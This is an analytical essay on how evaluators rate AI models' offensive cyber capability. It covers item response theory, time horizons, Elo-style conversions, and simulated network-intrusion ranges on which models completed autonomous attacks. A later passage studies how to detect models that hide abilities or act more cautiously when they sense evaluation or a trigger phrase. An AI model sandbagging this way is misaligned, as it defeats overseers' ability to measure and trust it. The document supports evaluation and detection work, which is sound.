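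The suite then had too few hard tasks to show where models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 begin to fail. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Even if Mythos Preview could solve only 61% of all tasks of this length, there would be about a 5% chance that it could solve all six in a random sample. The vertical axis of AISI's chart, as described in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, extends to four days, eight times the length of the longest task.

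Without the token limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons. The limit also keeps results comparable over time, but it means the published horizons describe models working with relatively few tokens. AISI's simulated networks allow up to 100 million tokens, forty times this limit.

### What a doubling is worth in Elo-style points

Suppose that all models lose the same number of logits per doubling of task time. For two models with horizons h₁ and h₂, the task length then cancels out of the comparison, just as difficulty does in the 1PL:

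gap in points = 173.7 × β × log₂( h₁ / h₂ )

With β = 0.6, each doubling of the horizon adds 104 points. A tenfold change in odds equals 400 points, which takes 3.8 doublings, or a horizon about 14 times as long. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months would then correspond to 266 points a year, and Lyptus's 5.7 months to 219 points a year. The larger token budget alone would have raised GPT-5.3 Codex's rating by about 180 points.

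The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. Readers can calculate the slope whenever an evaluator publishes both horizons for a model, because the horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper.

| Slope β (logits per doubling) | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Points per doubling | Horizon growth worth 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 | 69 | 54-fold |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 104 | 14-fold |
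| 0.8 | 3.3 | 139 | 7-fold |
| 1.0 | 2.6 | 174 | 5-fold |

CAISI printed no cyber ratings in July, so outsiders can't check any of these rates against its scale.

### When the exchange rate breaks down

The formula requires the same slope for all models. It would not apply to two hypothetical models, F with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.8, and G with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.4.

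| Human time | F's chance | G's chance | G's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 96% | 88% | −202 |
| 30 minutes | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| 2 hours | 31% | 50% | 139 |
| 8 hours | 8% | 31% | 278 |

G's horizon is twice as long as F's, but the gap between them in points depends on the success level, and so does their order. At 80% success, F's horizon is longer, at 18 minutes compared with 11 for G.

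On software tasks, a slope shared by all models seems to be a good approximation. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, and the shared slope predicted results left out of the fit better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for cyber tasks.

Even with a shared slope, difficulty may not rise in a straight line with log time. When Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty follow any rising curve in log time, the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and would be worth 346 points under the formula. For six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the curved fit changed the estimates substantially, in some cases moving them outside METR's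 own 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with ability estimates from their own Rasch-family model. After rescaling, the two series matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than METR's horizons matched Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons. In effect, METR's straight-line method measured ability and expressed it in minutes. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to convert such horizons into points, but there is reason to distrust the minutes themselves.

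Tasks of equal length also differ in how hard they are for AI, and this scatter flattens the curve. If difficulty at a given length has a standard deviation of s logits, the slope that an evaluator sees is roughly

β / √( 1 + πs²/8 )

With a true slope of 1.0 and s = 2, the visible slope is 0.62. A doubling would appear to equal 108 points, but it would equal 174 on a scale that estimates each task's difficulty separately, as CAISI's does. Rates taken from a horizon curve are therefore likely to be too low. The same effect makes average scores understate the gaps between models.

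How well human time predicts difficulty varies between task sets. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated task difficulty from AI results and compared it with human times. On 170 METR tasks, log human time rose linearly with difficulty, with a close fit (R² = 0.81). The same line predicted 92.3% of Cybench first-solve times to within a factor of two, but the fit was looser (R² = 0.45). *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) compared human time with difficulty on 1,676 tasks and found a rank correlation of only about 0.42. Where the relationship is this weak, a model's horizon depends a good deal on which tasks of each length are in the set.

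### Stopwatch or inference

The main advantage of human time is that people understand it. Peters argues that a policymaker who hears that models succeed half the time at offensive tasks that take a human six minutes knows what that means, and can ask what tasks of an hour or a day would require. A rating of 1,260 points doesn't lead to that question. Human times also don't change when new models arrive, whereas CAISI's difficulty estimates can shift each time it refits the scale.

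Measuring difficulty in human working time requires expert labour. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically had about four people attempt each task, and still had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of them. Four attempts at a 30-hour task, about the longest that METR has, take 120 hours of skilled work, and some attempts will fail. Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to time much longer tasks. This is already a practical limit for cyber, because the time horizons of the models to be measured exceed the longest tasks in AISI's suite.

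Inferred difficulty requires no expert time and works on any benchmark that enough models have attempted, but it has no meaning outside the test. Liu and colleagues suggest converting it into human time. They fit a two-parameter IRT model to results from several benchmarks, use the tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into minutes, and apply that conversion to the rest. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.3 times as much human time. They found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven, even though most of the benchmarks had no human times.

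CAISI could do something similar by timing experts on a few dozen of its cyber tasks, which seems worth the money even if the conversion is rough. The conversion would help least with the hardest tasks. Liu and colleagues had to leave out every Cybench challenge that no model had solved, because failures alone put no upper limit on difficulty. Timing a person is still the only way to tell whether such a task is slightly or far out of models' reach.

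## Simulated network attacks as a check on the scale

Each task behind CAISI's cyber scale is short and separate, involving a single competition challenge, browser bug or web application. An attack on a company's network is one long job in which each stage depends on the one before. If a model's position on the scale reflects general cyber ability, it should also predict how well the model carries out such an attack. Cyber ranges, which simulate networks, are a fair test of this because none of the four benchmarks CAISI pooled for its July cyber chart includes one.

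The Last Ones, built by AISI, has the most published results. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The attack has 32 steps in a fixed order, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as forming nine milestones. The model starts with access to the network and works alone until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens. AISI typically gives each model ten runs, then reports the average number of steps completed and how many runs completed all 32.

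### Why a chain is not 32 tasks

Steps in a chain depend on each other, as ExploitBench's flags do, which violates the one-parameter model's (1PL) assumption that tasks are independent. A model that gets stuck on step 12 never attempts steps 13 to 32, so counting those steps as failures would turn one obstacle into 21 failed tasks. It makes more sense to score only the steps the run reached, which gives 11 successes and one failure, and to treat the other 20 steps as missing data.

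Suppose a model has the same chance q of passing each step it reaches. Its chance of completing the range is q³², and it completes an average of q(1 − q³²)/(1 − q) steps.

| Chance of passing each step | Ability in points, relative to the 90% row | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −141 | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 130 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 294 | 23.3 | 52% |
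| 99% | 417 | 27.2 | 72% |

A gain of 417 points raises the share of attack runs a model finishes from 3% to 72%. On a single task, the same gain would raise a 3% chance of success to only 28%. Steady progress on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump to anyone who counts only completed attacks.

The number of steps a model completes also depends on its token budget, so a step count is hard to interpret without the token limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in a run, with no plateau.

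In practice, the steps are not equally hard. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A model that stalls like this may lack the skill for that step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

A model can fail a simulated network attack for different reasons, and only a missing skill would necessarily show up on separate tasks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or repair errors they caused themselves. Irregular scores multi-stage attacks with a separate method, which its *Introducing SOLVE+* presents as an extension of its method for single tasks.

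### GLM-5.2: four months behind, or nearly seven

In July 2026 AISI tested two open-weight models on its narrow tasks and on its ranges. The 70 narrow tasks fall into four difficulty levels: 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each attempt had a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

| Test | GLM-5.2 level with | Lag | DeepSeek V4 Pro level with | Lag |
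|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's cyber scale | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | no match given | – |
| AISI's narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

CAISI's scale and AISI's narrow tasks agree on GLM-5.2. The model matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and still did when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full suite of 96 tasks. This is good evidence that CAISI's placement does not depend on its particular choice of four benchmarks. But AISI's narrow tasks are also short and separate, so the agreement is not evidence about longer work.

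GLM-5.2's position on the scale implies that it should do about as well as Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, but it got only as far as Opus 4.5, the previous release. V4 Pro also did worse on this range than its results on narrow tasks suggested. Both models might therefore share a weakness in long tasks that the pooled benchmarks don't show.

The evidence for this is thin. AISI found broadly similar results on its other ranges, but it gives the range comparison less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also made no special effort to get the open-weight models to perform at their best, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Irregular likewise found GLM-5.2 strongest on short tasks, though that is probably true of most models.

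Runs with the same token limit also differ widely in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, so its lag might be shorter if the models were compared at equal cost.

Newer results suggest that open-weight models have no lasting disadvantage on ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 was released in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag is four or five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. Its estimate is somewhat shorter than the six to seven months that Epoch AI found for GLM-5.3 across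 many benchmarks.

### Kimi K3 and the order of the models

Kimi K3 is a cleaner test of the pooled scale because its position came entirely from ExploitBench, so the range results in the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment are independent of that position.

| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

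The models rank in the same order on the simulated attacks as on the scale. This is only weak evidence for the scale, because almost any cyber test would put the strongest US models first. Only the order of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 was in real doubt, and there was a 50% chance of matching that by luck.

The sizes of the gaps between models are a harder test. Kimi K3 passed an average of 17 steps in each of ten runs, or 170 in total, and failed nine of those runs, so its odds of passing a step were about 19 to 1. The same calculation gives odds of 11 to 1 for GLM-5.2, if none of its ten runs finished, and 81 to 1 for the US models, if the average of 28.5 steps belongs to the two with six and seven completions. The next table converts these odds into points, assuming all steps were equally hard, and compares the resulting gaps with those implied by ExploitBench.

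| Source of the gap | Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 | US models above Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 67 points | 332 points |
| The Last Ones, steps reached | 94 points | 254 points |
| The Last Ones, all 32 steps | 134 points | 343 points |

On both tests, Kimi K3 is much closer to GLM-5.2 than to the leading US models. The tests agree partly by luck, because ten runs per model leave wide margins of error. In the middle row, the 95% interval is about ±160 points for Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 and ±175 points for its gap to the US models. The US lead is clear, but on this calculation Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 could be chance. If GLM-5.2's runs all stopped at the same step, the evidence that Kimi K3 gets further would be stronger, but it would mostly reflect performance on that step.

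The range can also help when the pooled benchmarks disagree, as they do about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. This only slightly favours Mythos Preview, because two equally good models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

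Kimi K3's single completion is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. For an attacker who can retry without penalty, that figure matters more than the average number of steps. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert defenders.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed its hardest range, Zero Energy, without the route that designers had deliberately left open in The Last Ones, which was one of that range's most artificial features. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose design went through threat modelling and a security review. The range took five months to build, and AISI expected it to last much longer than it did.

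GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the public versions would perform.

If Sol also had 12 attempts and the whole range counts as one task, the models must be about 700 points apart for there to be even a 5% chance that one succeeds all 12 times and the other fails all 12 times. If the range instead behaves like a chain of 32 equally hard steps, a gap of about 500 points on each step would be enough. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for narrow tasks, with the slope of 0.6 logits per doubling used earlier, corresponds to only about 90 points over the four months between the two releases.

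So the chain effect makes the change look more abrupt than it was, but it doesn't explain all of it. Part of the rest may be a real jump in general ability, or Zero Energy may depend on a skill in which these models differ unusually widely. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI saw both Astra models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges. Sol's zero also applies only to one budget and set of prompts, and AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

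The results for the same two generations are very different on short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three kinds of these tasks.

| Short tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 94% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 100% | 85% |
| Evasion | 52% | 51% |

GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores put no upper limit on its lead, so the top two rows are compatible with a gap of 500 points. The evasion scores convert directly to a gap of 7 points, and would be compatible with 500 only if nearly every evasion task were either trivial or nearly impossible for both models. Any single gap would be a compromise that describes neither evasion nor Zero Energy well.

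CAISI has not published a position on its scale for either Astra model, so this does not show that the scale failed to predict the jump. CAISI would have difficulty estimating a position with its current benchmarks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, so that benchmark can no longer measure how far ahead the model is.

Success rates on Zero Energy can't separate the two Astra models either, but GPT-6.2 Astra is faster. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The 1PL doesn't take speed into account, so fitting it to these successes would give the two models equal ratings.

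Zero Energy is also hard to place on a scale of difficulty, because AISI cannot quantify how much harder it is than The Last Ones. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, which made the range easier. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there are fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI plans a version with starting points both outside and inside the network, so that it can measure breaking in and moving around separately.

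### Why nobody is defending the network

The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no team monitors the network or responds to an intrusion. A model can therefore solve either range without showing that it could stay hidden from people looking for it.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report for RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators now need to test models against active defenders because models have become too capable for simpler tests. They add that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

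Human defenders give the AI model an opponent, as in chess, and their skill complicates a common scale. If λ is the skill of the defending team, the chance of success becomes something like σ(θ − δ − λ). With one network and one team, an evaluator could estimate only the sum of the network's difficulty, δ, and the team's skill, λ, so a low success rate could be due to a well-built network or a skilled team. Separating the two would require the same team to defend several networks, or several teams to defend the same one.

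A team that has watched one intrusion will also know what to look for in the next, so ten runs would no longer be repeats of the same test, even though software can reset the range after each one. Staffing the runs would be expensive too. Eleven runs at GPT-6 Astra's median time add up to about 470 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks for one person monitoring them.

A live team of defenders could change both how often models succeed and how far apart they are. Their presence would mainly test the models' evasion, and Irregular found almost no difference in evasion between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The large gap between the two on Zero Energy might therefore be much smaller if people were defending the network.

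## Tests of the statistical assumptions

GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy and about level with it on evasion tasks. The one-parameter model (1PL) can't reproduce both results, because it assumes that the ratio between two AI models' odds of success is the same on every task. It also assumes that each result is independent evidence and that a task is equally hard for all AI models of the same ability. Outsiders can't test these assumptions on the task-by-task results behind CAISI's scale, because CAISI hasn't published them. Most of the available tests use other data, much of it about safety or general knowledge rather than hacking.

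### One ability or several

Mythos Preview's July scores put it 116 Elo-style points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57.2% to 40.7%) but 39 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond (65.6% to 70.5%). If a single ability explained both results, the gaps should have the same sign and a similar size, although a wide spread of task difficulties can shrink a gap without reversing it.

Sampling error could easily explain why the order reverses on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The deficit there is 4.9 percentage points with a standard error of 3.9, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Sampling error is less likely to explain why the gaps are 155 points apart. CAISI's published standard errors imply a standard error of 33 points for that difference, so it is 4.7 standard errors from zero. The published errors are probably too small for ExploitBench. The wider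 guess used earlier, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between vulnerabilities, raises the standard error to 57 points, but chance would still produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

The four US and Chinese models with both scores form six pairs. This pair has the largest discrepancy, and choosing it after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Allowing for all six pairs raises the chance of a discrepancy this large arising by luck to at most about 4%. However, both models attempted the same tasks, so some of the luck cancels and the true standard error is probably smaller. On balance, the difference looks real.

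Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, shows nearly the same pattern against GPT-5.5, with gaps that differ by 144 points. Anthropic's models may be relatively better at exploits and OpenAI's at competition challenges. But both comparisons use GPT-5.5's scores, so an unusually good result for GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond would affect both.

A 1PL fit to these two benchmarks alone would give a single gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview comes out about 43 points ahead if the benchmarks count equally, about 18 points behind if every task counts equally, and about 73 points ahead if every ExploitBench flag counts as a task. None of these figures describes either benchmark well, because Mythos Preview has about twice GPT-5.5's odds of capturing a flag but about four fifths of its odds of solving a challenge. A browser maker would care about one of those ratios much more than the other,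 but couldn't recover either from the pooled rating.

Differences in performance between kinds of task contradict the 1PL only if they vary from model to model. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), which reviews results on Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and InterCode, finds language models stronger at cryptography and forensics than at memory corruption or obfuscated reverse engineering. If every model has that profile, the weak categories contain harder tasks, and one ability score per model is enough. Checking whether the profile differs between models requires each model's results by category.

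Studies of other AI data have mostly found more than one dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which UK AISI researchers co-wrote, covers eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, of which 134 had complete enough results for the analysis of dimensions. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors are refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The third is less certain, and the paper's robust conclusion is that there are at least two.

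None of those eight benchmarks measures cyber capability. One would also expect safety to have several dimensions, because models that refuse harmful requests tend to refuse harmless ones that look similar. In that study, abilities on two harmful-request benchmarks correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. Two hacking skills are more likely to improve together than these safety abilities are.

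Researchers outside Epoch AI have refitted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with four abilities instead of one. The four roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-ability version. But none of the four abilities is specific to cyber, and so many scores were missing that the researchers needed extra assumptions to arrive at a single set of abilities.

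Adding ability dimensions to a statistical model does not always improve its predictions. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on four kinds of behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and following detailed instructions, with 40 attempts at each prompt. It hid a tenth of the results and fitted several statistical models to the rest. In all four categories, the versions with two or three dimensions matched the visible results best but predicted the hidden ones worst.

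The number of AI models tested may explain the disagreement. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used 65 models and found that several abilities predicted scores on unseen tasks better than one. Its best version combined a general ability that affects every question with more specialised ones. In the safety study, which had 134 models, a second and a third ability also improved predictions for models left out of the fit. CAISI's overall fit has 35 models, fewer than either study, and CAISI hasn't said how many are in the cyber fit. The cyber fit may have too few models to estimate several cyber abilities reliably, even if several exist.

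### Unequal slopes and the tenfold rule

A task's discrimination is the slope a in

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a(θ − δ)

and the 1PL sets it to 1 for every task. With other slopes, a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds by 10^a.

| Slope of the task | Odds ratio for a 400-point gap | Stronger model's chance if the weaker has 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 2 | 100 | 99% |

Real slopes vary more than this. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), the fitted slopes range from 0.27 to 8.11 and average 2.72. With the slopes rescaled to average 1, a 400-point gap multiplies the odds by 1.3 on the flattest item and by nearly 1,000 on the steepest.

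*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested the assumption of equal slopes and rejected it on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The 1PL, which assumes equal slopes, still scored better on seven of the eight under the BIC, a common criterion for choosing between statistical models. The BIC penalizes each extra parameter, and separate slopes add hundreds of them. The researchers attribute this result to the penalty and do not take it as evidence that the slopes are equal.

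The slopes probably do differ, but they are hard to estimate reliably. When the researchers split the models into two halves and fitted each separately, the 25 AdvBench prompts with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 28% of that steepness in the other. A prior on the slopes raised the figure to 68%. With fewer models, chance would have a larger effect on the fitted slopes.

The best argument for CAISI's choice of the one-parameter model (1PL) is that it can predict hidden results better than the two-parameter model (2PL). In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, it did so in all four categories, although the 2PL fitted the visible results better. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a similar problem with the 2PL on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The 30% of questions that were most informative under the 1PL reproduced the AI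 models' ranking on the full test with an average correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.77 for the 30% selected using the 2PL.

The 1PL is also simpler for developers whose models are rated. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state what they mean by capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates when slopes vary. A developer's model could then rank below a rival that solved the same number of tasks, because the tasks the rival solved had steeper fitted slopes. If CAISI let slopes vary, it would have to defend them and give up its unit, which depends on equal slopes.

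Ignoring the slopes does little harm to rankings. In the guardrails study, abilities from the 1PL and the 2PL correlated at 0.977. A model's ability reflects many tasks, so steep and flat slopes largely balance out. But on any single task, the odds ratio can be far from ten.

### What "strong predictive performance" would need to show

CAISI gives "strong predictive performance" as one of its two reasons for using the 1PL model, but it has not published a figure for it or described a test. The phrase could refer to several tests, some much harder to pass than others.

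The easiest test is to predict randomly hidden results, as Truong and Koyejo did. A harder test hides all of a model's results on a benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues go further and hold out both models and tasks. They fit their statistical model to 55 AI models, then use a few answers from each of ten new ones to predict those models' scores on other tasks. Their best method had an average error below 7 percentage points after 16 questions.

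CAISI's published scores allow a crude version of the harder test. If GPT-5.5's ExploitBench score were missing, an evaluator could estimate it from Mythos Preview's score and the 39-point gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The estimate would be 63%, but CAISI measured 41%. The same method predicts 40% for Opus 4.8, which scored 38%. These two results are weak evidence about the full fit, which uses more benchmarks and models, but they show why an average error over many predictions would be more informative than a few good examples.

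A useful test would also compare the 1PL with alternatives, because its error might seem small without a comparison. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) predicts full test scores for successive runs of one evolving agent from 100 questions. The 1PL's error averaged 2.92 percentage points, hardly better than the 2.94 from choosing questions at random, while the error of a 2PL with several abilities averaged 1.97.

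Even accurate predictions of scores would not confirm the tenfold rule. Suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks have a slope of 0.5 and half have a slope of 2, and that a model solves 50% of each half. A model 400 points stronger solves 76% of the first half and 99% of the second, or 87% overall. The 1PL predicts 91%, which is close, even though the odds of success rise by a factor of 3.2 on half the tasks and 100 on the rest, rather than by a factor of ten on every task.

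Predictions for individual tasks would reveal the error. Researchers often score these by log-loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability predicted for the actual outcome, so lower is better. In this example, the 1PL would have a log-loss of 0.38 for the stronger model, and the true slopes would give 0.30. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a benchmark about refusals, used log-loss to test whether the main problem was assuming equal slopes or assuming a single ability. Giving each question its own slope made predictions of hidden results worse, while replacing one ability with three cut the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263, so the main problem was the single ability.

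The most direct test of the 400-point rule would use repeated runs. CAISI could take pairs of models that its fit puts 400 points apart, group the tasks by type and difficulty, and calculate the odds ratio in each group. It would have to estimate the difficulties from other models to keep the test fair. The rule holds if the ratios stay near ten. If they range from three to a hundred, the points still rank the models, but a given gap in points no longer corresponds to a fixed odds ratio.

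### Counting the same evidence twice

The 1PL assumes that results are independent, but the flags in one ExploitBench exploit chain clearly aren't. Results on separate tasks can also be dependent. Challenges from the same competition often have the same authors, who reuse tricks and file formats, so a model that can use an author's favourite trick will do better than expected on several challenges.

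The correction for correlated flags also applies to correlated tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from four competitions, or about 10 from each. Suppose, as a guess, the average correlation r between tasks from the same competition is only 0.1 after allowing for ability and difficulty. The 40 tasks then provide about as much information as 40 / (1 + 9r), or 21, independent tasks, and the correct interval is 38% wider than one that assumes independence. An evaluator with the table of results could estimate r by checking whether models that do better than predicted on one task also do so on others from the same competition.

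AI models can be near-duplicates too. Successive versions from one developer share training data and methods, and some models are trained on another model's outputs. A fit that includes five related models treats their results as five independent measurements of each task's difficulty. For this reason, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* included at most three models from any one family among its nine, and left out two candidates trained with the same recipe as a model already chosen. CAISI needs several generations from each developer to draw its trend lines, so it can't exclude related models in the same way. If its 35 models carry as much information as 15 unrelated ones, the standard errors of the task difficulties should be about 1.5 times as large as they would be for 35 unrelated models.

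Resampling whole groups of related tasks would give more accurate intervals. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits a 1PL model to 250 security tasks, which each agent attempted four times, and gets its intervals by refitting the model to resampled data 300 times. It estimates that 66 tasks have difficulties above the strongest agent's ability, with an interval of 48 to 78. An evaluator who suspects that results on related tasks are correlated can use the same procedure but resample whole competitions, or whole vulnerabilities with all their flags, instead of individual results. The intervals then widen to account for the correlation without a separate estimate of r.

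### Tasks that are harder for only one model

Under the 1PL, a task has one difficulty for everyone. Psychologists use the term differential item functioning for a question that is harder for one group than for another of equal ability, such as a mathematics problem whose wording confuses foreign students. Similar problems occur with AI models.

Contamination makes a task easier for one model, while a refusal makes it harder. If a model that would solve 40% of a benchmark has memorised the answers to a tenth of the tasks, it solves 46%, which raises its rating by about 43 points. If a model that would solve 60% refuses a tenth of the tasks, or runs out of tokens on them, it solves 54% and its rating falls by the same amount. In a 1PL fit, the whole change appears as a change in ability in both cases.

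All four benchmarks in CAISI's cyber fit are public, so developers could have trained on them. For software engineering, CAISI answered Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 with results from PortBench, a private benchmark that it calls uncontaminated, but it has no such benchmark for cyber. Even a few dozen private cyber tasks would let it check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public ones.

Agent software can also change which tasks are hard. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, adding an agent harness improves results more than moving to the next model generation. The gains are largest on web challenges and smallest on cryptography that needs new mathematics. CAISI gives every model the same agent program, which is fair if all models benefit equally from it, but GPT-5.5's better results in Codex suggest that they don't. *Improving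 Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia measured such effects for two open models on Cybench and InterCode by changing one setting at a time.

If the 1PL were true, leaving out one model should change the estimated difficulties only by chance. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* left out each of its nine models in turn, and the difficulties moved by a median of 14 to 21 points, depending on the category, compared with only 5 to 6 points in simulated data that obeyed the 1PL. A few prompts moved by more than 1,800 points. Even so, the order of the prompts hardly changed, and the estimated ability of the omitted model moved by at most 14 points. The difficulty of a single task is therefore much less reliable than a rating that averages over hundreds of tasks.

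An evaluator can also use person-fit statistics to look for models with improbable patterns of results. A model that solves hard tasks and fails easy ones may have memorised the hard ones, or it may be hiding what it can do. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested one such statistic on models that the researchers had told to be unusually cautious because they were under evaluation. The statistic caught 90% of the runs in which models did this only for one type of request, and 97% of those in which they did it only after a trigger phrase. It also wrongly flagged 10% of normal models.

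When the models were more cautious on every request, the statistic flagged only 35% of the runs, because a uniform change looks like a difference in ability. This change shifted the ability estimates by a median of 1.69 logits, or 294 points. Comparing the new estimate with an older one for the same model flagged 84% of these runs. The runs used safety prompts and simple instructions, and a model that had learned to hide its cyber skills could be harder to detect. But the method requires only the results and the task difficulties, so CAISI could apply it to its existing data.

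A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. The same researchers found that one model's score changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions after two months, when chance would explain about 2%. They reached the model through an online service, which is also how CAISI tests American models. If a developer changes the model behind a name, results from before and after the change should be treated as coming from separate test-takers.

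### Few models, many tasks

Psychologists developed item response theory (IRT) for human tests, which usually have many people and far fewer questions. AI evaluations usually have the reverse, with a few dozen models and hundreds or thousands of tasks. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang and colleagues studied how this affects the estimates. They also looked at the distribution of abilities, which in AI may be lopsided or clustered rather than bell-shaped.

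The study used simulated data because nobody knows the true ability of a real AI model. It took task parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks so that the simulated data would resemble real data. It then generated tables of results under three common IRT models, fitted those tables, and compared the estimates with the values used in the simulation. It repeated this across 18,000 conditions with four estimation methods.

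| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Assumes a distribution of abilities, averages over it, and finds the most likely task parameters |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws many plausible sets of abilities and task parameters |
| Variational inference | Replaces the full range of plausible values with a simpler distribution that is quick to fit |
| Pseudo-Siamese network | Trains a neural network with separate branches for models and tasks |

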